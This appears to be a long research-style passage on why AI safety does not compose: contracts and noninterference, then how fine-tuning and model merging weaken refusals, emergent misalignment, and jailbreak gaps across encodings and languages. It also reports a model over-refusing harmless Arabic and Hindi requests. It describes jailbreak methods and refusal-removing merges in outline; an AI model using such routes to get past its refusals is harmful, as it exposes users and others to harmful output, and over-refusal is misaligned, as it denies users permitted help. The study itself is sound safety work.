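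The model also assumes that the rules stay the same when a system gains new capabilities. This is reasonable when capabilities connect through a visible interface, but not when they share weights, because training a new ability can change the old ones and nobody can list the rules by inspecting the weights.

### Writing down the assumptions

The check on u₁ showed that u₁ does not lead to f as long as u₂ is absent. The inference to the combined system failed because it left out this condition. Engineers keep track of such conditions with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method for verifying large systems in parts.

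Each component M comes with a contract consisting of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behaviour. As *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines it, M fulfils the contract if every behaviour of M either satisfies G or occurs where A is false. A common notation is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩.

To combine M₁ and M₂, the engineer must *discharge* each component's assumptions, which means showing that they follow from the other component's guarantees and known facts about the surroundings. If M₁ guarantees G₁ unconditionally, and G₁ implies M₂'s assumption A₂, then M₂'s guarantee G₂ holds in the combined system.

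For the office assistant's message tool, the assumption might be that the text it receives contains no private data, and the guarantee might be that it sends none out. The assumption held for the dictated test messages, but after integration no component guarantees it. The engineer therefore can't show that it holds, and discovers the problem before anything leaks. The engineer could add a filter in front of the message tool, but would then have to show that the filter works.

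Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the failure in the three-point example seems too strong. A message tool that refused any text labeled "private" would be a better-designed component, and it would stop the leak if the labels were reliable. The theorem does show that a developer cannot rely on component checks that leave out their assumptions.

Assumptions can also depend on one another in a circle. Suppose two clerks each promise to sign a contract eventually if the other eventually signs. If both wait forever, neither breaks the promise, but the contract remains unsigned. Circular assumptions cause less trouble when the guarantee is that something will never happen. Suppose each of two components is guaranteed to behave correctly at the next step if the other has behaved correctly so far. If both start correctly, then by induction both always behave correctly. Safety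 properties such as "never send private data to an outsider" usually allow guarantees of this form.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI agents. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives conditions for chaining security controls. One condition is that anything a control requires must either hold at the start of the chain or be guaranteed by an earlier control. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), developers build an agent's tools from modules that come with their own guarantees, so whoever deploys the agent need not establish every assumption from scratch. The paper warns that a proof applies to a model of the system and cannot show that the model matches the world. For example, the system may record a payment as within budget even though the service charged extra fees.

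Some assumptions are not guaranteed by any component. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes two projects that verify separate concerns, such as memory and tool calls, and then combine the results. The systems it covers most often check which tools an agent calls and in what order. These checks do not establish that an identifier the agent supplies partway through a task, such as an account number, is genuine. An agent could therefore follow the permitted sequence and still pay the wrong person.

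### Secure systems that leak when connected

Some properties can be lost when components are connected, even if every component has them. The classic example comes from military computing, where one system might hold both secret and unclassified data. Engineers wanted to verify each component separately and conclude from those checks that users without clearance would learn nothing secret from the combined system.

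One definition of this aim is *noninterference*, which requires that deleting all the secret inputs does not change the outputs that unclassified users see. It suits deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. For systems that can respond to the same inputs in several ways, researchers generalised the idea to require that whatever an unclassified user sees is compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. In 1987 McCullough showed that such properties are not composable, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts.

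Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, give a counterexample with two systems.

1. System A receives secret signals and may send any number of its own.
2. At some point A sends a public "stop" signal. It then announces publicly whether the number of secret signals before the stop, sent and received, was odd or even.
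3. System B does the same, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

Each system is secure on its own. Someone who sees A output "odd" cannot tell what secret inputs A received, because A may have sent an extra signal that changed the count.

When the two systems are connected, each receives all the secret signals the other sends, and B also receives A's stop signal. Both systems count every signal that passes between them. If no secret input arrives from outside, the two counts are equal, so the announcements agree. If one system announces "odd" and the other "even", an unclassified observer can tell that somebody outside has entered secret data. The extra signals, which used to hide the inputs, are now in both counts and cancel out.

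A feedback loop can reveal an entire secret by cancelling the randomness that hides it. Suppose a device receives two secret bits, h and g, generates a random bit r, and publishes h ⊕ g ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It also sends r over a secret channel. The published bit looks like a coin toss whatever h is. But if an engineer connects the secret channel to the input for g, the device publishes h ⊕ r ⊕ r, which equals h.

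*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why Abadi and Lamport's composition principle does not apply to confidentiality. The principle covers properties that can be judged from a single run of a system. If every run satisfies such a property, so does any subset of those runs. Confidentiality, however, depends on which other runs were possible. A system that can produce every combination of secret inputs and public outputs reveals nothing about the secrets. If all runs are removed except those in which the public output repeats the secret input, the output always discloses the secret, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system.

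The rule for the office assistant can be of either type. A rule that no message may contain a line from the salary folder can be checked in a single run. A stricter rule would be that outsiders can infer nothing about the folder from the assistant's behavior. If the assistant declines to discuss redundancies only when the folder contains a list of them, its refusal reveals that the list exists, which breaks the stricter rule even though the assistant quotes no private data. A tester would have to compare runs with different folder contents to find this.

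There are two known ways to make a safety property carry over from the parts to the whole. One is to require a stronger property of each component. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting components that satisfy *restrictiveness*, a property McCullough proposed, produces a system that also satisfies it. Roughly, restrictiveness requires a secret input followed by a public one to have the same publicly visible effects as the public input alone. System B fails this requirement because a secret signal just before the stop changes its announcement. Restrictiveness and noninterference are equivalent for the deterministic systems that noninterference originally covered, so the problem arises in systems that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. Language models are usually in this group because they normally choose their words partly at random.

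The other way to preserve safety is to restrict how the parts connect. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that also preserves it. McLean found that running systems side by side or in a one-way chain generally preserves a wider class of confidentiality properties, but connecting them with feedback generally does not. This is a problem for AI agents because they work by feedback. The model calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to decide on the next call.

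### Privacy losses that add up

Not every form of secrecy behaves so badly. *Differential privacy* limits how much the published results of a computation can depend on any one person's data. A randomised procedure M has privacy loss at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

Suppose an analyst publishes two results, with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂. Replacing one person's record changes the probability of any particular first result by a factor of at most e^ε₁. Given that first result, it changes the probability of any particular second result by a factor of at most e^ε₂. The probability of seeing both changes by at most the product of these factors, e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the losses add up. Ten results with a loss of at most 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1. Replacing one record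 then changes the probability of any single result by a factor of at most 1.11, and the probability of all ten together by a factor of at most 2.72.

The bound on the second result holds whatever the first result was, so the analyst may look at one answer before choosing the next question. The guarantee weakens by a known amount with each use, so the data's owner can set a budget and stop answering questions when it runs out.

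The definition was worth choosing for this reason, but it would not make the office assistant safe. A tool that can send the salary folder word for word has no finite ε, so the assistant's total loss has no finite bound either, however small the losses from its other tools are.

### When only the inputs change

Few AI components have contracts or privacy budgets, and most have only test results. A failure rate measured in a test can still carry over to the integrated system if the component stays the same and its inputs do not change too much.

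Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability after integration. Suppose that integration makes no input more than r times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ r · P(x) for every x. If the component failed at rate p in the test, its new failure rate is

Σ Q(x) ≤ r · Σ P(x) = r · p,

where both sums run over the inputs on which it fails.

As computed earlier, a thousand trials without a failure on randomly drawn inputs bound the message tool's failure rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If integration makes no input more than five times as likely, the rate afterwards is at most about 1.5%. But the input whose probability rises most determines r. Suppose texts with hidden instructions were one in 10,000 test inputs and are one in 100 after integration. Then r is at least 100, and the bound on the failure rate is 30% or higher.

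The true rate may be much lower than this bound, but we can't tighten the bound without more information, because the worst case is possible. If the tool fails on every text with hidden instructions and on nothing else, its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, the full hundredfold increase that the bound allows.

When integration creates inputs that the test could never have contained, no finite r exists. A component that never failed in the test may fail on every new input. If the new inputs make up a share d of the total, and the others become at most r times as likely, the best guarantee is a failure rate of at most d + r · p. With d at 2% and r · p at 1.5%, this bound is 3.5%, which might be acceptable for some purposes. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who can raise d by publishing more hostile web pages.

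Developers of systems with several components could add up the components' failure bounds. If each of three tools fails at most 1.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4.5%. This sum bounds the chance of a leak only if someone has also shown that the whole system is safe whenever all its parts work, which assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to establish. In the salary example, information leaked even though every component met its own standard.

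The calculation also requires the component to give the same responses to the same inputs as before. Once the developer trains the weights further, the old p gives no bound, even if the inputs have not changed.

### Parts without specifications

Contracts require specifications, and Kästner and colleagues argue that machine-learned components lack them in the usual sense. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down what makes an answer correct.

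Their main example is a photo-captioning system that other researchers had studied. It has three learned components. A detector looks for objects from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model without access to the photograph writes 500 plausible sentences with the detected words. A ranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and chooses one.

One photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector found most of this but also reported a computer that was not there, and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and setting the confidence for everything in the photograph to 100%. The new caption was worse, because it described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, and the photograph showed no person.

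Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction gave more weight to the glasses, and that the language model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses, though they admit that it is hard to be sure. Another possible explanation, based on the bound in the last section, is that making the first component more accurate moved the others outside the range in which they worked well. Detectors seldom report complete certainty about everything, so the corrected list was probably unlike the lists that the later components usually received.

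A second photograph shows how hard it can be to assign blame when each component does something questionable but none clearly breaks a rule. The system described the photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had turned it into an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence although it ranked only 108th of the 500 for plausibility.

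Kästner and colleagues compare this with a program that calculates taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the final form. Each step's output is either correct or incorrect for its input, so if the form is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty step. Correcting that step should never make the whole program less correct, though it may expose a mistake elsewhere that the first one had hidden. A captioning component, by contrast, has only an accuracy. Because accuracy is an average over examples, it does not establish what the next component can rely on for any particular photograph.

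Kästner and colleagues also reply to their own argument by noting that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either. Most are informal texts that leave out side effects or cover only part of the behaviour, and many programs have no written specification. In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, a full specification would have to include how air moves through the rooms. Engineers still build such systems in parts, as they did with telephones. The researchers therefore see learned components as a harder case of a familiar problem, and suggest writing partial specifications where possible. For example, a captioning system should always produce a short description, whatever objects the detector finds.

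This reply is fairly convincing for safety at a visible interface. A developer can state that text from the salary folder must not go to an outside address, and can check each message against that rule, even though nobody can specify everything a language model should write. The reply is weaker for abilities that share a model's weights. The captioning components exchange lists of words and sentences, which an engineer can inspect and correct, but abilities inside a single model have no such exchange for anyone to specify, even partially.

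## What happens to safety when a new skill is trained or merged into the same weights?

Developers usually add an ability to a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of the new task. Researchers call the resulting change in the weights a *task vector*. If θ_base stands for the weights before this training and θᵢ for the weights after training on skill i, the task vector is

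τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base.

This is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model. *Model merging* gives a model several skills by adding such lists to the base weights:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

The formula describes task arithmetic, the simplest merging method, in which each coefficient λ sets the strength of one skill. Other methods adjust the task vectors first. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where one vector raises a weight and another lowers it. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest. Merging needs no further training, so anyone can download specialised versions of an open model and combine them.

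It may seem surprising that adding weights works at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from the same base keep each internal unit in roughly its original role, so the numbers that a developer adds together refer to the same things. Networks trained from scratch arrange their units differently, and averaging two of them usually ruins both. The survey also gives a bound for the average of two models. Its loss (a measure of error) exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

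(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Models with a common base lie close together, which makes the bound tighter. It gives little assurance about safety, though, because the loss is normally an average over ordinary text. A model could stop refusing harmful requests with hardly any change in that average.

### How harmless changes add up

Suppose that a model refuses a certain harmful request whenever some internal quantity, the refusal margin, is above zero. In the base model the margin is 1.0. Training on maths lowers it by 0.6, and so does training on code. With either skill alone the margin is 0.4 and the model still refuses. With both task vectors at full strength the margin is

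1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2,

and the model complies.

In this example, maths and code each lower the margin by as much as they would alone, and the failure appears only because refusal has a threshold. But a tester who records only whether the model refused will see a two-way interaction, with maths and code as a minimal unsafe set. If each skill lowered the margin by 0.3 instead, the model would refuse with any three skills and comply with any four, so a team could test every pair and triple without seeing a failure.

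A tester who measured the margin could have predicted the first failure from the two separate tests. Averaging the two models would have prevented that failure, because coefficients of ½ leave a margin of 0.4. In real models, nobody knows a single margin like this, and the changes may not simply add together.

The example also suggests why fixed test prompts can mislead. A model with a margin of 1.0 and one with a margin of 0.1 both refuse the plain request, but an attacker whose wording lowers the margin by 0.5 succeeds only against the second.

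### SkillSafe-Bench

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging could make an aligned model less safe. They used a classifier to judge the models' answers to fixed prompts. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) also tested merged models against known jailbreaks. Their benchmark is called SkillSafe-Bench.

One experiment used 120 merged models, one for each combination of three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), two skills, four merging methods and five coefficients between 0.2 and 1.0. One skill was ordinary maths, and the other came from a public fine-tune with its refusals removed. Each merged model received only one of the two skills, so the experiment did not test whether two harmless skills can damage safety when combined.

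The main measure was the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The researchers used a fixed set of 400 requests and counted a response as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful. This rule matched their hand labels on 84 of 100 responses.

Before merging, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests and Llama with 17%. Adding maths lowered both rates at every coefficient, to between 8% and 18% for Qwen and between 6% and 8% for Llama, but most of the fall came from the way the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral was weakly aligned to begin with, complying with 48% of requests, and maths raised its rate to as much as 66.5%. The refusal-removing skill raised the rate for all three models, to as much as 61% for Qwen, 55% for Llama and 65% for Mistral.

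Ma and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned base can tolerate a benign skill that would weaken a poorly aligned one. That is plausible but rests on a single weakly aligned model. They also found that the merging method changed the rates by at most 3.5 percentage points. Each merge used only one task vector, so there were no conflicts for TIES to resolve, and the choice of method may matter more when developers merge several skills.

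The next test used an automated search that adapts its wording to the model, on 50 of the requests chosen at random. Unmerged Qwen's compliance rate rose from 24% to 48%, and the rates for its maths merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%. Unmerged Llama's rate rose only from 20% to 22%, and none of its maths merges exceeded 12%. This difference between Qwen and Llama had not shown up with fixed prompts. For Mistral, which already complied with at least half of the requests, the search added almost nothing on average.

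The researchers then tried a small set of publicly known jailbreak prompts, which do not adapt to the model but were more effective. Qwen's maths merges complied with 66–76% of the requests and Llama's with 22–24%. The researchers repeated the comparison on three more bases with the same prompts. The rates below are for each base alone and with maths merged in at a coefficient of 0.6.

| Base model | Fixed prompts, alone | Fixed prompts, with maths | Jailbreak prompts, alone | Jailbreak prompts, with maths |
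|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Gemma looked safest on fixed prompts but was among the weakest against jailbreaks. Most of the merged models' weakness was already in their base models. The larger Qwen may be an exception, since adding maths raised the number of successful jailbreaks from 27 of 50 requests to 35, but the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

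The labels "fragile" and "robust" also depend on the attack. Under the automated search, the Phi-4-mini merge complied with 32% of requests and the Gemma merge with only 4%, the reverse of their order in the table. Ma and colleagues think the search worked badly on Gemma, which seems right given how often the other prompts succeeded. A low rate under one attack may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness.

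### Merging several skills

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a small test of real pairs, which merged every possible pair of five task-specific models, ten in all, for each of two sizes of Llama 2. The average compliance rate on fixed harmful requests was 0.0 for both sizes. This is encouraging, but a test with fixed requests cannot measure how much each merge reduced the refusal margin.

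Merging skills into the same weights can reduce performance on them. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), researchers checked four adapters (small sets of added weights, each trained for one task) and merged them one after another into Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school maths problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. The score on a harder maths test barely changed. When one of the four adapters was defective, the drop in school maths roughly doubled, to 21.7 points.

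*HiP-LoRA* (2026) attributes such losses to accumulated drift, in which adapters that look harmless alone can together move the model far from its original weights. Training the adapters to limit changes in the most sensitive directions cut the average loss after a TIES merge from 13.8 to 4.7 points. Neither paper measured safety. But models also learn to refuse in training, and there is no obvious reason why interference that affects arithmetic would not affect refusal too.

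### Can the weights reveal a dangerous skill?

Ma and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a developer could compute before merging. They started with a public copy of each base from which somebody had removed the refusals, and subtracted its weights from those of the base. In each layer they kept the few directions that accounted for most of this difference. These directions span what they call the *safety subspace*, S. The overlap of a task vector τ with S is the share of its squared length that lies inside S:

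overlap = ‖P_S τ‖² / ‖τ‖²,

where P_S τ is the part of τ that lies in S.

For Qwen, the overlap was about 0.001 for maths, code, medicine, finance and law. This is roughly what chance would give, since a random direction in 4,000 dimensions has an expected overlap of 0.002 with an eight-dimensional subspace. The overlap was 0.99 for the refusal-removing vector, but this is partly expected because the researchers had built S from the same kind of refusal removal.

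The signal missed other dangerous vectors. One public model, trained by a different method to drop its refusals, complied with 63% of harmful requests but had an overlap of 0.001. Merging it into Qwen raised Qwen's compliance rate from 20% to 47%. Of six public models advertised as uncensored, five complied with at least 42% of requests, but only one of those had an overlap near 1. A general instruction-following fine-tune with no harmful purpose had an overlap of 0.034 and raised Qwen's rate to 28%.

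The proposed repair removes the part of each task vector that lies in S and merges the rest. For the refusal-removing skill that matched S, this lowered the compliance rate on fixed prompts from 46% to 18% for Qwen and from 31% to 18% for Llama, both close to the rates before merging. Maths scores hardly changed. Mistral returned to its original 48% on fixed prompts but still complied with 66% under the automated search. For the uncensored model with almost no overlap, the repair lowered the rate only from 47% to 45%. For a third uncensored model, which had an overlap of 0.32, it lowered the rate from 62% to 42%.

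If no task vector has a component in S, their sum has none either, however many skills the developer adds. In principle, this repair would therefore remove any damage to refusals that comes from inside S, for every combination of skills. But the failures above show that much of the damage can come from outside S.

Two skills can also weaken the same safety behavior when their task vectors don't overlap. Suppose the refusal margin is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a certain request sets x₁ and x₂ to 1. One skill lowers the weight w₁ by 0.6 and the other lowers w₂ by 0.6. The task vectors (−0.6, 0) and (0, −0.6) are at right angles, but together they lower the margin for that request by 1.2.

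In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small Gemma model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and another to refuse harmful prompts. Although the two task vectors were almost at right angles, all four merging methods produced models that refused well but had largely lost the ability to classify. The researchers attribute this to the refusal vector being four to five times as large as the classification vector in each layer. Here the safety behaviour survived the merge, but a large skill vector could presumably overwhelm a small safety vector in the same way.

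### Blending a model with its untrained ancestor

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (October 2025), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that a merge can leave one safety measure unchanged and badly damage another. They merged instruction-tuned models with their base models to reduce overconfidence, and tested safety as a secondary check.

Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 60.7% and 62.5% across all blends, compared with 58.4% for the instruction-tuned model alone. On a test of toxic text, however, blending in only 10% of the base weights lowered Gemma-3-12B's safety score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 82.8 to 58.1. If Gemma's score had changed in proportion to the weights, it would have been about 82. Safety can therefore drop much faster than one would expect from the simple sums in the refusal example.

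Hu and colleagues argue that such blends add no new risk to the world because the base models are already public. This argument is of little use to a company that is about to give its users the blend in place of the safer model. Hu and colleagues also say that no blend is less safe than its base, but Qwen's blends scored up to 2.5 points below its base on the toxicity test, which could be noise.

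### Ordinary training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without any merge. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this could happen even when the training data had no harmful content, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Fraser and colleagues have since replicated the result on Mistral-7B. The effect can be large. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the older Llama-2-7B complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on school maths and 46.4% after training on code.

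Results on newer models are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same kind of maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. SkillSafe-Bench found no such harm from maths on that model. Merging versus fine-tuning cannot explain the difference, because a task-arithmetic merge of one skill with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. The studies may have used different training data or trained for different lengths of time. Developers therefore cannot infer from one safe maths fine-tune that another will be safe.

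Researchers are still uncertain why harmless data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which later training can easily change. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. A third is that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, the much longer initial training on general text. Similarity between the new data and the original safety data may also matter. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. If so, much of what the model learned about harm could survive, which would help explain why developers can often restore the refusals.

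Prevention also seems feasible. In *Unforgotten Safety*, two methods that reuse stored examples from earlier training kept harmful compliance below 2% and lowered performance on the new task by less than two points. But *SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that defences generally address one round of fine-tuning, whereas a model in use may go through many, each starting from weights that the last one changed.

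The order of training can also matter. Merging by task arithmetic is a sum, so it makes no difference which skill the developer adds first. For training in sequence, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports that Ung and colleagues found more damage when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Order also mattered for the WordPress plugins, but an engineer could look at the text that passed from one to the other.

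### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues later produced it with medical, financial and extreme-sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals, in which the model carries out requests it used to decline. A model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful, so a developer who reran only the refusal tests could miss the problem.

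How often this happens is in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in twelve open models and got consistent misalignment in only two, mostly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) supports some of this caution. Narrow training did produce misalignment in that study, but small changes to the data had large effects on it. A few good examples at first seemed to correct the model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened these out, the model could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

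*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that benchmark results can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a general loss of ability can look like misalignment. It therefore compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports the model's abilities and refusals alongside its misaligned behaviour. This design is useful for testing any new skill because it helps separate the effect of the skill from the effect of further training in general.

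One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that narrow bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one, which then appears everywhere. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* states this view. A result from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fits it. They used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This does not prove the explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

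Trying to remove misaligned behaviour can make it harder to test for. The persona paper cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use in production. All three reduced the misaligned behaviour, but some of it remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones, so a model would pass a test that left those contexts out.

### How far do abilities overlap inside a network?

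If each ability had its own part of the network, a developer could change one and leave the others alone. The smallest candidates for such parts are neurons, units that each compute a single number and pass it on. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were largely mistaken in their long-held belief that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job.

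Shone and Dunlap (2026) found similar evidence at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has a clear function, adding the name "John" to the output, but serves two abilities. It does this when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A developer who switched off this neuron to make the model worse at hacking would also affect its answers about the Bible.

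Even neurons that each have one easily described job can combine to cause a failure that none of them causes alone. Suppose one neuron detects harmful requests and adds 1.0 to the refusal margin. Training has connected two others to the same margin: one detects French and subtracts 0.6, and the other detects requests for code and subtracts 0.6. The model refuses a harmful request in French and a harmful request for code, but complies with a harmful request for code in French, because the two subtractions total 1.2. Call blocking and call forwarding also had one clear job each, but together they let Alice's call reach Carol.

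Knowing what every neuron does would help an engineer find such a case, but there are many combinations to check. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations tested in a Qwen model raised loss by 2.9%. That still leaves 320 neurons in a layer for each word or part of a word, and 320 neurons form 51,040 pairs. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both studies measured loss on general text, so they do not show that the neurons a model can do without are irrelevant to refusals.

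Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap found this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) when they compared models before and after fine-tuning, including some with emergent misalignment. This helps explain how training a narrow skill can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour, since the skill and the behaviour may depend on the same neurons.

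The same study examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. A model that seems to lack a dangerous ability when tested may therefore still have it. The developer should repeat the test after every later merge or round of training, even one that has nothing to do with computers.

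## Does safety training on one ability cover the model's other abilities?

Safety training can miss abilities that a model already has before that training begins. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on text in many languages and formats. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that no safety example covered, and answer it like any other request.

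*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first clear statement of this problem and called it *mismatched generalization*. Its main example is a harmful request written in Base64, an encoding that represents data as plain characters. The models had presumably learned to read Base64 from the web, but their safety training probably contained nothing like it. Claude v1.3 refused a request in English but carried it out when it was written in Base64.

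Wei and colleagues also described a second kind of failure, in which the wording of a request makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks based on the two kinds of failure succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tested. Most of those prompts came from a set of 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had refused when asked plainly. The 96% figure covers both kinds of attack, so it does not show how much mismatched generalization contributes by itself.

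Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Since then, developers have extended that training, and it can generalize beyond its examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted automated attackers better than earlier models did, including attackers quite different from those used in its training.

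### Measuring a gap

Suppose a model complies with 30% of harmful requests that come with a picture. Its safety training may not have covered pictures, or it may comply with 30% of harmful requests in any form. To find out which, a tester has to give the same model the same requests as plain text. Without this baseline, a high failure rate shows that the model handles these requests poorly, but not that two abilities interact.

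Chance also produces apparent gaps. If a model refuses each request with probability 0.9, independently each time, it will comply with about 10% of the requests it refused the first time, even if they are repeated word for word. Testers can account for this by running each request several times in both forms.

### English and other languages

The largest early gap in safety coverage was between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share of requests that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

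Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested each model at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran each prompt ten times per configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses.

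A model can fail in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because Swahili is hard for it, or because somebody translated the request badly. To separate such causes, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their formula for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

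where σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety and δ is the change in that safety in the language at hand. The second bracket describes the difficulty: β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is the added difficulty of this request in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so English is the baseline. When τ was unusually large, native speakers sometimes found a severe mistranslation.

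English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's. Grok's average failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests explain little of this gap, since correcting for answers that showed incomprehension changed Grok's failure rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models often showed the older pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese, although their overall failure rates were only 4–7%.

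*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) ran the same requests on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between low-resource and high-resource languages was within one percentage point. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that 99.11% of responses were harmless in English and at least 99.6% in each of the six other languages tested. But the model also refused about 1.1% of harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi, compared with 0.37% in English, so some of the difference may come from extra caution in those languages.

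Smaller and older models still have a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and found no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With no failures in 75 trials, the true English rate could still be up to about 4%, which would make the gap a little over half as large as it looks. These figures exclude requests to reproduce song lyrics. Llama had reproduced lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, so counting its Yoruba responses as safe would have measured its ability rather than its safety.

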